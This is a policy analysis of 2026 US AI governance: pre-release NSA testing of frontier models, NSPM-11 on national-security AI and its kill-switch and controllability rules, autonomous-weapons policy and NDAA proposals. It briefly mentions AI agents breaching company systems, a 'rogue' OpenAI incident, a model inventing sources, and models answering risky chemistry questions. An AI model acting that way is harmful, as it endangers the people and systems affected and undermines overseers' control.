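Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 asking developers for 90 days' early access to their models, but he called off the signing hours before the ceremony. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an investor and Trump's AI adviser until March, phoned him that day to object, as did Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reported that OpenAI supported the order, so the industry was also divided.

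A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the draft order was "just something doomers wanted" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Trump himself told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want anything "that's gonna get in the way of that lead".

The objection had some merit. If the American lead is eight months, a 90-day wait uses up more than a third of it, and a 30-day wait about an eighth. But a wait before release mainly delays sales. The developer can keep using the model for its own research, and the government gets it earlier than it otherwise would. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that develop advanced models, so they had a commercial reason to object as well as a patriotic one.

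### What Trump ordered on June 2

The order he did sign, Executive Order 14409, covers testing in its third section. The procedure has five steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and keep it up to date. Trump gave them 60 days to set it up.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
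3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that definition.
4. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which can be long before the public does, though news reports often miss this. If the order had applied to Mythos Preview, the government could have had the model for up to a month before Apple or JPMorganChase, and it would have helped choose which companies got it next.

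Commerce fared badly under the order. The Federal Register text lists the department, acting through the head of NIST, among several offices that the lead agencies must consult about the scheme. The NSA's director must consult a shorter list about what counts as a covered model, and Commerce isn't on it. Trump didn't mention CAISI. On a strict reading, the director sets only the threshold for covered models. The usual reading, which the law firm Cooley adopts in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), is that the director also designates individual models.

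The NSA's choice of threshold will affect which models are covered. Suppose it used CAISI's hacking test and set the threshold at 50%. GPT-5.5 would be covered, but Opus 4.6, which scored 46%, would not. However, CAISI capped how much text each model could process, and models usually solve more problems when they can work for longer, so Opus 4.6 might pass 50% under a higher cap. The NSA therefore has to choose both a threshold score and how much text models may process during the test, and outsiders will not know what it chose for either.

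The order covers hacking but not biological or chemical weapons, although the administration reportedly told developers in August that it would review models for help with biological weapons too. It provides no new money for the work and does not specify what happens if the government finds a model dangerous. Trump also ruled out using this section of the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

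### Declining the test but not the label

Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes an objection from Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technologies. "You can decline the program," he wrote. "You can't decline the label." He said the NSA applies the label using a classified benchmark that a company can't see or contest.

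He is right about the text. Once a model is on sale, the NSA can test it as any customer could and decide that it is covered. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored, and the order provides no way to appeal. Before release, though, the NSA can test a model only if the developer provides it. A developer that declines can probably launch its model without being labelled as covered. The NSA would then be testing the public version, and because that version has refusals and filters in place, the result would probably understate what the model can do.

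The label imposes no legal duty, so its effect depends on what else the government can do to a company. The ban on mandatory licensing applies only to one section of the order. Within two weeks of signing the order, the administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to restrict the release of its most advanced model, according to KEYT. These actions give developers good reason to cooperate even without a legal duty.

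*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes a voluntary framework with "mandatory implications". *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days, and notes that the framework could become a basis for more substantial oversight. Although the scheme is legally voluntary, a company that sells to the government or fears export controls has much less freedom to decline.

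Other critics think the review isn't compulsory enough. The Congressional Research Service warns that some dangerous models will get past the review if major developers decline to take part, the NSA defines covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. It also points out that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems gives attackers a new target.

The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, worries about the 30-day limit. Developers and government testers may disagree about how serious a weakness is or how to fix it, and even an agreed fix takes time to roll out. It is unclear what happens if the limit passes before a fix is in place.

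The administration argues that a short window makes a voluntary scheme workable. Sacks called the change from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because laboratories could now comply without delaying releases. That is plausible if government testers work alongside the company's own in the last weeks before a launch. Developers can also approach the government while still building a model, so a cooperative developer could give testers more than 30 days in total. But Sacks is measuring success by the absence of delays, and if testing never delays a release, it has probably never found a problem that took long to fix.

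### The instruction to stop publishing

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI could keep testing models internally. The instruction came amid concern that people could use advanced models to mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some officials complained that Trump had assigned a new group to do work CAISI was already doing.

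No written instruction has become public. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal only that AI policy was a "whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed.

The report nevertheless alarmed Ted Budd, a Republican senator, who wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26. In the letter, published by Senator Budd's office (2026), he welcomed the NSA's role and expertise. But he argued that open findings help outside researchers improve their tests, and that CAISI's public reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He asked the two officials to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and to let it publish "to the extent possible". Other members of Congress were asking similar questions by August.

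CAISI kept publishing some work. NIST's list of the centre's releases includes assessments of two models that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August, a joint study with Britain's AI Security Institute, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. The claim in an Associated Press report, carried by ABC News in November, that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. The pause seems to apply mainly to tests of American models, so a bank can't read federal assessments of the models it probably uses.

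There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help an attacker, and a high score shows spies which model to steal. But developers publish much of this information themselves. Anthropic had already announced that Mythos Preview could find flaws in every major operating system. A CAISI score would have given a thief little new information, but it would have shown customers whether Anthropic was exaggerating.

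Even the officials who gained from the order soon disagreed. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Cairncross thought Bessent's Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokesperson said the two were working closely together.

### A finished framework that stayed secret

The agencies apparently met their August 1 deadline. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House didn't publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Wang (2026) noted in *White House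 finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials also didn't say when companies would start using the framework.

It makes sense to keep the benchmark's questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models on them. That reason doesn't apply to the rules of the procedure, and keeping those secret makes it hard for a smaller developer that didn't see the draft to judge whether to take part. The June order subjects the government's access to limits on "use", but outsiders can't tell whether those limits stop the NSA from using an unreleased model for its own hacking during the 30 days.

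On August 4 the White House told developers at a meeting that it would leave open-weight models out of the testing. The same day, Cairncross told a security conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted the whole planet to prefer American open-source AI, as Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports. He spoke alongside the head of Reflection AI, an American open-model developer that has an agreement with the Pentagon. The administration argues that open models lower costs, support academic research, and let companies and governments use AI without sending sensitive information to a supplier.

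Those are good reasons to want open models, but they do little to justify leaving them untested. A weak open model would fall below the NSA's threshold anyway, so the exemption affects only open models dangerous enough to be covered. Testing before release matters most for those models, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

The exemption has done little harm so far because the strongest open models of 2026 were Chinese, and their developers were never likely to give the NSA early access. CAISI can still test these models after release, as it did with DeepSeek V4. The exemption will matter more if Cairncross succeeds and American companies start to publish open models at the frontier.

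Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, noted that the framework came only weeks after AI agents breached companies' systems in July. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". Cairncross defended flexibility, saying that a traditional regulatory regime would strangle the industry and "would be obsolete 48 hours after" officials finished writing it. He called for a structure that lets companies and the government share information and react quickly. Detailed rules do age fast, but a duty to submit a model for testing wouldn't age in the same way, because the agencies could keep updating the test, as Trump had already told them to do with the classified benchmark.

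### "We want access to all the models"

Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference in Maryland that the agency wanted access to "all the models" and would use it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on government computers, or obtaining a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba didn't name any company or say whether one had handed over an unreleased model, so his remarks don't establish that the testing scheme was operating.

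He also made testing a model harder to separate from using it. The NSA was reportedly already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Being both a tester and an eager customer gives the agency mixed motives. It might overrate a model's danger to get the model early and delay its spread, or play down a risk because it wants to use the model. There is no public evidence that it has done either.

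### Who is better placed to judge

The NSA has the stronger claim to test models' hacking skills. Its staff attack and defend real networks, so they know which of a model's skills would matter in an attack. They can also test a model against secret systems and compare its abilities with what foreign spies can already do. CAISI can do some of this through the TRAINS Taskforce, but only if other agencies lend it people and information.

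The NSA has no such advantage in chemistry or biology. In October CAISI's partner Scale AI published DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject, experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best answered about 67% correctly.

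More worryingly, models usually answered a question even after recognising that it might have a harmful use. Scale's researchers had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. A test of hacking ability would not reveal this weakness in the models' safeguards.

DualChem also suggests a way to reconcile secrecy with publication. Scale published the overall results but kept the questions private so that developers can't train on them. The NSA could probably do the same for hacking by publishing whether a model crossed the threshold and keeping its tasks and any details of American defences classified. Rivals would learn little from the result, but customers could use it and developers could at least dispute it in public.

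Neither office is very independent. CAISI relies on the companies' goodwill, and it has become closer to the White House. In October Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the planned move to problems coordinating with Commerce. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being near the president could bring the centre more attention and money, which it needs.

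The NSA depends less on the industry's goodwill, but Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that it has too much power over its own process. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu also criticizes the lack of public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, since that status can give a company access to the strongest models before its competitors.

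Liu proposes that NIST write and publish those criteria, and that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors to do the testing. The assessors would come from nonprofit research centres that the government funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and part of MITRE. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they take no money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Using outside assessors would add time to a process that has only 30 days. The centres also work under Pentagon contracts, so they would not be independent of the department that includes the NSA.

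Some members of Congress want to write testing into law instead. In July, six House members from both parties proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits, with Commerce accrediting the auditors, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would let the commerce secretary study whether CAISI should become a separate agency within the department. With an audit law, testing would no longer depend on developers' goodwill, and Commerce would regain some of the role it lost in June. But the law would also create the kind of compulsory requirement that Trump ruled out in his order, so he would probably have to sign something he "just hates", or Congress would have to override his veto.

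## The June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security agencies

On June 5, 2026, three days after his order on testing models before release, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on how the military and intelligence agencies buy and use AI. It replaced NSM-25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024. Both presidents wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, but Trump's memorandum shifted the main restrictions from what agencies can do with AI to what suppliers can do to them.

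### Biden's memorandum and its companion framework

Biden wanted the United States to lead in developing safe AI, to use it for national security, and to help write international rules for it. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, notes that Biden's memorandum applied mainly to the government rather than private companies. A companion framework published at the same time contained the detailed rules.

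The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. It also barred them from removing humans from steps critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, but only after rigorous testing and with trained people overseeing it.

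Other uses counted as "high-impact" and needed extra safeguards. These included identifying people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Before using AI this way, an agency had to weigh the expected benefits and risks in writing, test the system in realistic conditions, and have it evaluated by people who hadn't built it. It also had to train operators and keep monitoring the system afterwards. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these safeguards for up to a year.

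Biden gave civilian testers a large role. He made the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing, and told it to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. He left the most sensitive work to other agencies, directing the NSA to build classified tests of hacking ability and the Energy Department to build classified tests for nuclear and radiological risks.

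The framework prohibited several things that the law allowed. But it was weaker than its list of bans suggests, because some of the bans covered conduct that was already illegal and agencies largely policed themselves.

### The four pillars of NSPM-11

Trump built his policy on four "pillars", which the White House text sets out in a page or so:

- **Adoption:** agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay".
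- **Adaptation:** agencies are to adapt commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers, and build their own only where a commercial product won't do.
- **Assurance:** systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, agencies must test them, and no company may be able to disable or alter them without government approval.
- **Accountability:** agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

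The two presidents' rules compare as follows:

| | NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | A specific list, including some lawful uses | Censorship, "ideological bias", unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact uses | Listed, with minimum safeguards | No list, but a new governance policy due in 90 days |
| Testing models before public release | Voluntary, led by Commerce, with classified tests at the NSA and Energy | Left to the June 2 order |
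| Testing systems that agencies use | Specific steps for high-impact uses | A general duty, with standard methods due in 120 days |
| Suppliers | Easier contracting to widen competition | Several suppliers, no unapproved changes, termination for a "pattern of conduct" |
| One-year waiver | Excuses an agency from a safeguard | Lets an agency keep working with an excluded supplier |
| Allies | Shared norms for responsible use | Shared findings about foreign AI threats |

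The waiver rules show how the priorities changed. Agencies needed a waiver to skip a test under Biden, but under Trump they need one to work with a company that has broken the policy.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accuses Biden's memorandum of imposing "ideological mandates" and fostering "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The second charge is hard to reconcile with the memorandum, in which Biden told agencies to simplify contracting so that more companies could compete. Agencies may still have come to rely too heavily on one supplier despite that instruction.

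Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their buying rules so they could quickly bring in the best models from several vendors. He wanted to close the gap between the models available to the public and to national security staff. Hegseth had already set a 30-day target for that gap at the Pentagon in January. Trump extended the aim to the intelligence agencies but set no number of days for the gap.

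The memorandum also directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with willing companies to protect their models from theft. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet employees, run joint red-team exercises and help secure data centres. The text does not exclude companies whose contracts the government has ended, so the NSA could help guard a model that the Pentagon refuses to buy. That would make sense, because a stolen model is dangerous whether or not the Pentagon uses it.

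### Who can switch a system off

The rule against "kill switches" may allow exceptions. Trump wrote that no company may be able to prevent the use of a system, disable it, degrade it or "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval". Read strictly, the approval condition might apply only to modifications, which would forbid any power to disable a system. In the fact sheet, however, it also applies to disabling and degrading. On that reading, a company could keep an emergency stop if the government had agreed to it beforehand.

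Trump told agencies to secure this "through contractual clauses or other means". A contract can penalise a company for switching off a model, but the company can still do it if the model runs on its own servers. An agency that wants to rule this out has to run its own copy on hardware it controls, which requires a lot of chips. That may be one reason Trump also ordered a plan for new high-security computing centres.

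The rule could also slow updates. If fixing a dangerous fault in a fielded model counts as a material change, the supplier has to get approval first. Trump's memorandum doesn't define "material", and a cautious supplier might ask about every patch. For weapons and intelligence systems, this is probably worth the delay, because an agency shouldn't find itself using a different version from the one it tested.

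Two of Trump's definitions bear on who controls a system. Steerability concerns shaping how a system behaves internally, while controllability concerns watching what it does and taking "corrective action as needed". For example, an intelligence agency steers a model by training it to flag weak evidence. If the model starts inventing sources anyway, an analyst who notices and takes it out of use is exercising control.

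Neither definition specifies who must have the ability. An agency can partly steer a commercial model with written instructions, but changing its internal behaviour usually requires access to its parameters, which the companies behind the best closed models guard closely. So an agency will often depend on its supplier for the steerability Trump demands, even though he is trying to reduce the supplier's power. Open-weight models avoid this problem, which may be one reason he encourages their use.

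The definition of controllability is also loose. "Corrective action as needed" could mean stopping an agent halfway through a task or changing its settings a week later. The difference matters far more for an agent working inside a foreign network than for a tool that summarises documents.

### Ending contracts, and the one-year waiver

To enforce the supplier rules, Trump ordered the defence secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts and subcontracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" against the four pillars. The clause plainly responds to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the clause's targets as companies that "wish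 to limit how the government uses their products".

The text is broader and vaguer than that. A company could violate any of the four pillars, including the one about making models available without delay. The text doesn't specify how many refusals make a pattern, or whether conduct from before June 2026 counts. It also doesn't specify whether a company has done anything wrong if it openly states a limit in contract talks but has no technical means of enforcing it.

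The memorandum allows two kinds of termination. In a termination for default, the government ends a contract because the supplier broke it, and the supplier may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. In a termination for convenience, the government ends the contract without blaming the supplier and pays for the work done so far. Suppliers find a termination for convenience very difficult to challenge in court. The agency doesn't have to show that milder measures were unavailable, as it would under the supply-chain laws. Termination for convenience also doesn't label the company a national security threat, which makes it the more proportionate way to drop a supplier over a disagreement about terms.

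Agency heads can make exceptions. Suppose the Secretary of Energy wants to find out whether an excluded company's newest model could help someone design a nuclear weapon. The department runs national security systems of its own, so its secretary can grant the waiver, in roughly these steps:

1. The secretary sets up a waiver process, which the memorandum permits but doesn't require.
2. The secretary finds that working with the company is necessary for national security. "Test and evaluation arrangements" are among the purposes Trump lists, along with urgent operations and the sharing of threat intelligence.
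3. The department adds safeguards and closer oversight. It might run the model on an isolated network and log every request.
4. The secretary sets an end date. A waiver granted on January 15, 2027 could run until January 15, 2028 at the latest.
5. By February 14, 2027, which is 30 days after granting it, the secretary reports the waiver in writing to the president's science adviser and national security adviser. A deputy can't do this instead.

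The report comes after the decision, so the secretary doesn't need the White House's permission. Having to sign personally will still discourage some agency heads, especially if the president has denounced the company. Trump doesn't require them to tell Congress, and he leaves open whether they can renew a waiver after a year.

It is less clear who would sign a waiver for the NSA. Trump gives that power to the defence secretary for certain Pentagon systems and to the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies' systems, and the NSA is both a Pentagon agency and an intelligence agency. Who signs could decide whether a model like Mythos gets a waiver, since Hegseth himself had excluded Anthropic. A waiver would lift only the memorandum's own rule, so the Pentagon would probably also need an exception to the separate supply-chain designation.

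### Three readings, checked against the text

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, and Michael Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon under Biden. Nguyen argues that Trump treats speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off". The memorandum's assurance pillar supports his view, because in it Trump orders "rigorous" testing and asks for common methods, a test range and research on making systems controllable.

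But the memorandum doesn't make agencies wait for these safeguards before adopting AI. The faster buying rules and the standard test methods were due on the same day, so an agency could bring in models before it had an agreed way to test them. A company that breaks the policy can lose its contracts, but the memorandum sets no penalty for an agency that skips a test and names nobody who can stop a launch. Nguyen lists "independent evaluation" among the new safeguards, but the word "independent" does not appear in the memorandum, so the agencies that want the systems could end up evaluating them.

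Nguyen overstates the contrast between Biden's use of a civilian standards body and Trump's decision to bring testing "in-house". Trump's memorandum doesn't mention the Commerce Department, so the civilian role is gone from this document. But Biden had also assigned classified tests to the NSA and the Energy Department, and the civilian testing he ordered was about what a public model might help a criminal or spy do. Most of Trump's testing clauses concern whether a system works for the agency using it, which the security agencies have always had to check for themselves.

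Horowitz finds "more continuity than change" in policy, which is mostly right about the aims. Both presidents wanted faster buying, more technical staff, more computing power, better protection of American models from theft, and commanders who remain responsible for what AI does. Both also added a classified annex. The description is less accurate about the rules, because Trump dropped the specific bans and the safeguards for high-impact uses and added a new threat against suppliers.

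Horowitz mainly doubts that the administration will carry out the memorandum's accountability provisions. He thinks human accountability works only if those enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he doubts that this White House does. Outsiders can do little to enforce the memorandum because it creates no rights that anyone can use in court, and the waiver reports go to presidential aides. Biden's memorandum created no such rights either, so his rules depended just as much on officials' good faith. Horowitz served in Biden's administration, which may make him more willing to trust it, but his point would apply to any president.

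The privacy group EPIC takes the harshest view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), objecting that Biden's framework set out concrete steps for protecting rights and that Trump put nothing similar in its place. This was correct on June 5, because Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" immediately and his ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" mostly repeats existing law. An agency could lawfully buy commercial data about Americans and have a model combine it into profiles without clearly breaking the ban.

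EPIC leaves out the replacement that Trump ordered. He gave the White House budget office and a committee that sets security standards for sensitive systems 90 days to write a governance policy. The policy should be as consistent as possible with the rules for civilian agencies in a 2025 budget office memorandum, which do require testing, impact assessments and human oversight for high-impact uses. If it follows those rules closely, many of Biden's safeguards could return. But the phrase "to the extent appropriate" allows it to follow them loosely, and the order left agencies without common rules for at least three months.

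EPIC also correctly notes that Trump's memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", and objects that the Constitution and privacy laws protect many noncitizens too. A president can't narrow those protections by memorandum, and this one is subject to existing law, so the likelier harm is that officials will handle noncitizens' data less carefully than the law requires.

The memorandum alarmed EPIC, but Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed it in a statement by Rocco, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the memorandum a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". That description fits the text better than Nguyen's reading or EPIC's, because Trump kept governance as a goal but scheduled it to arrive with the models or after them.

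### What was due, and what has appeared

The first set of products was due on September 3, 2026, 90 days after the signing, and the second on October 3. The most important were:

| Due | Product | Who had to produce it | Would the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Update of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Defence secretary | Probably, since earlier versions are public |
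| September 3 | Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the budget office | Not specified |
| September 3 | Classified annex | Not specified | No |
| September 3 | Plan for computing centres and an AI test range | Science adviser and the budget office | Not specified |
| October 3 | Faster buying rules | Pentagon and intelligence agencies | Not specified |
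| October 3 | Strategy for managing AI risk | Pentagon, Director of National Intelligence and NSA | After White House review |
| October 3 | Standard test methods | Pentagon, through the NSA, and Director of National Intelligence | "Where appropriate", after White House review |

There was no public sign of any of these by early December. That is no evidence that the classified annex was unfinished, and officials may have finished other items without announcing them. It is stronger evidence that the weapons directive had not been changed, because the Pentagon has always published it, and officials, lawmakers and researchers were all waiting for the new version. The law also requires the Pentagon to brief Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some members would know about a change before the public did.

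The missing governance policy matters most for civil liberties. Without it, agencies have no published, shared replacement for the safeguards Trump cancelled in June, though each may have kept its own rules.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once a person has activated them, can select and attack targets by themselves, as well as "semi-autonomous" weapons that attack only targets a person has chosen.

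The Pentagon's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from this directive. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that this doesn't require a person to control the weapon by hand. For example, a commander could study an area, decide that a weapon is suitable there and launch it, and the weapon could then find its own target.

Most new autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before the military fields them. The Pentagon's head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews for an "urgent military need".

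A week after Trump ordered the update, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding, compresses testing or reduces commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians. Crowell & Moring thought the update could radically change American policy.

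Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the directive, was calmer. He wrote that people already expected an update and that it made sense given how fast the technology was changing. The outcome depends on what the new version says. Trump left that almost entirely open, asking only that the directive respect the chain of command, fit the four pillars and undergo a yearly review.

For frontier models, the biggest question is whether the directive should cover software as well as weapons. A language model is more likely to draft a list of targets than to steer a missile. If a person approves the list, the weapon may not count as autonomous, even if the model chose every target and the person had 20 seconds to check each one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain" as a weapon system, including the software that combines sensor data and picks targets. Just Security's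 *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* prefers tighter definitions within the existing directive, since officials and critics often use the same terms for different things.

CSIS is right about where the danger lies, because a careful review of the missile won't reveal a bad assumption in the target list. But its proposal would be hard to apply. Almost any program that sorts intelligence could contribute to a strike, and requiring two rounds of senior review for all of them would overwhelm the reviewers. A narrower rule might cover only software that recommends particular targets.

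The Pentagon is building up its autonomous forces without waiting for new rules to govern them. On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the officials in charge want it to begin operating by October 1, 2027 and plan to send Trump their choice of commander by January 7. The new command needs authority from Congress, but the officials wrote that if Congress doesn't grant it, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

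### What Congress has required and may add

Congress had already written some of its own rules into the 2026 defence act. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the act requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days whenever it waives Directive 3000.09. The notice must be unclassified and describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. This is a stronger check than Trump's supplier waiver because the notice goes to people who don't work for the president.

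The same act requires the Pentagon to create a standard way of assessing AI models, covering performance, security and testing. The deadline is June 2027, eight months after Trump's test methods were due, and the Pentagon doesn't have to finish assessing its major systems until January 2028. By then it may have replaced most of the models it uses now. The assessments are compulsory only for systems with at least 500 users a year, which easily includes GenAI.mil but might exclude a powerful hacking model used by a small NSA team.

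Another provision required the Pentagon to set up a committee to prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, but has no dedicated budget or staff. As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that the Pentagon had set up the committee.

Both chambers proposed to go further in the 2027 act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the version the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10. This version would put the 2023 directive's review process and its "human judgment" standard into law, so that Hegseth could not remove them by rewriting the directive. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The military would also have to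 record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

These requirements clarify what equipment a weapon needs, but as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out, the bill doesn't specify what human judgement would involve. An operator could have a working stop button and still be watching too many drones to use it in time.

The committee also wanted the Pentagon's independent test office to check that autonomous systems work against an adapting enemy. Hegseth had already halved that office's staff, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two thirds. Unless Congress restores the money, the office would have more work and far fewer people. Separately collecting reports of failures and near misses would be cheaper, and would begin to fill the gap left in January, when Hegseth asked for usage figures but not error rates.

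The Senate committee would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The ban is narrower than Biden's cancelled rule, which also covered steps critical to informing the president's decision. A model could still help prepare the options put before a president, or help choose targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had tried to ban in a separate bill.

A House Armed Services Committee bill would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to software for mission planning and target selection. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calling this a "big change". Like Trump, the committee wanted both speed and safeguards. A committee draft also included a framework for deploying new models rapidly and a programme for reporting AI incidents.

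By mid-October, the House had passed its bill and the Senate's had cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The latest text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated December 8 and was not yet law. It includes sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, deputy directors for the independent test office, and a trial of automated data security tools for AI systems. The rules on human judgement, target selection and nuclear launch come from the earlier committee versions. Negotiators often rewrite or drop such provisions, so those rules are still proposals.

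Nguyen wanted Congress to write Trump's ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into this year's legislation. That would stop a later president from cancelling it by memorandum, but it wouldn't address Anthropic's original objection, which was to surveillance the law already allows. To do that, Congress would have to decide which lawful uses of Americans' data should become illegal once a model can analyse all of it. The Arms Control Association notes that the Senate committee's protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in rival Democratic bills.

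## The 18-day export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In his June 5 memorandum, Trump told national security agencies to ensure that no company could switch off the AI systems they rely on. A week later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Parts of the NSA lost a tool that its red teams had used to test classified networks. Lutnick withdrew the control on June 30, after 18 days.

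### One model, two levels of protection

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public, so Anthropic had to prevent ordinary users from using the model's hacking ability.

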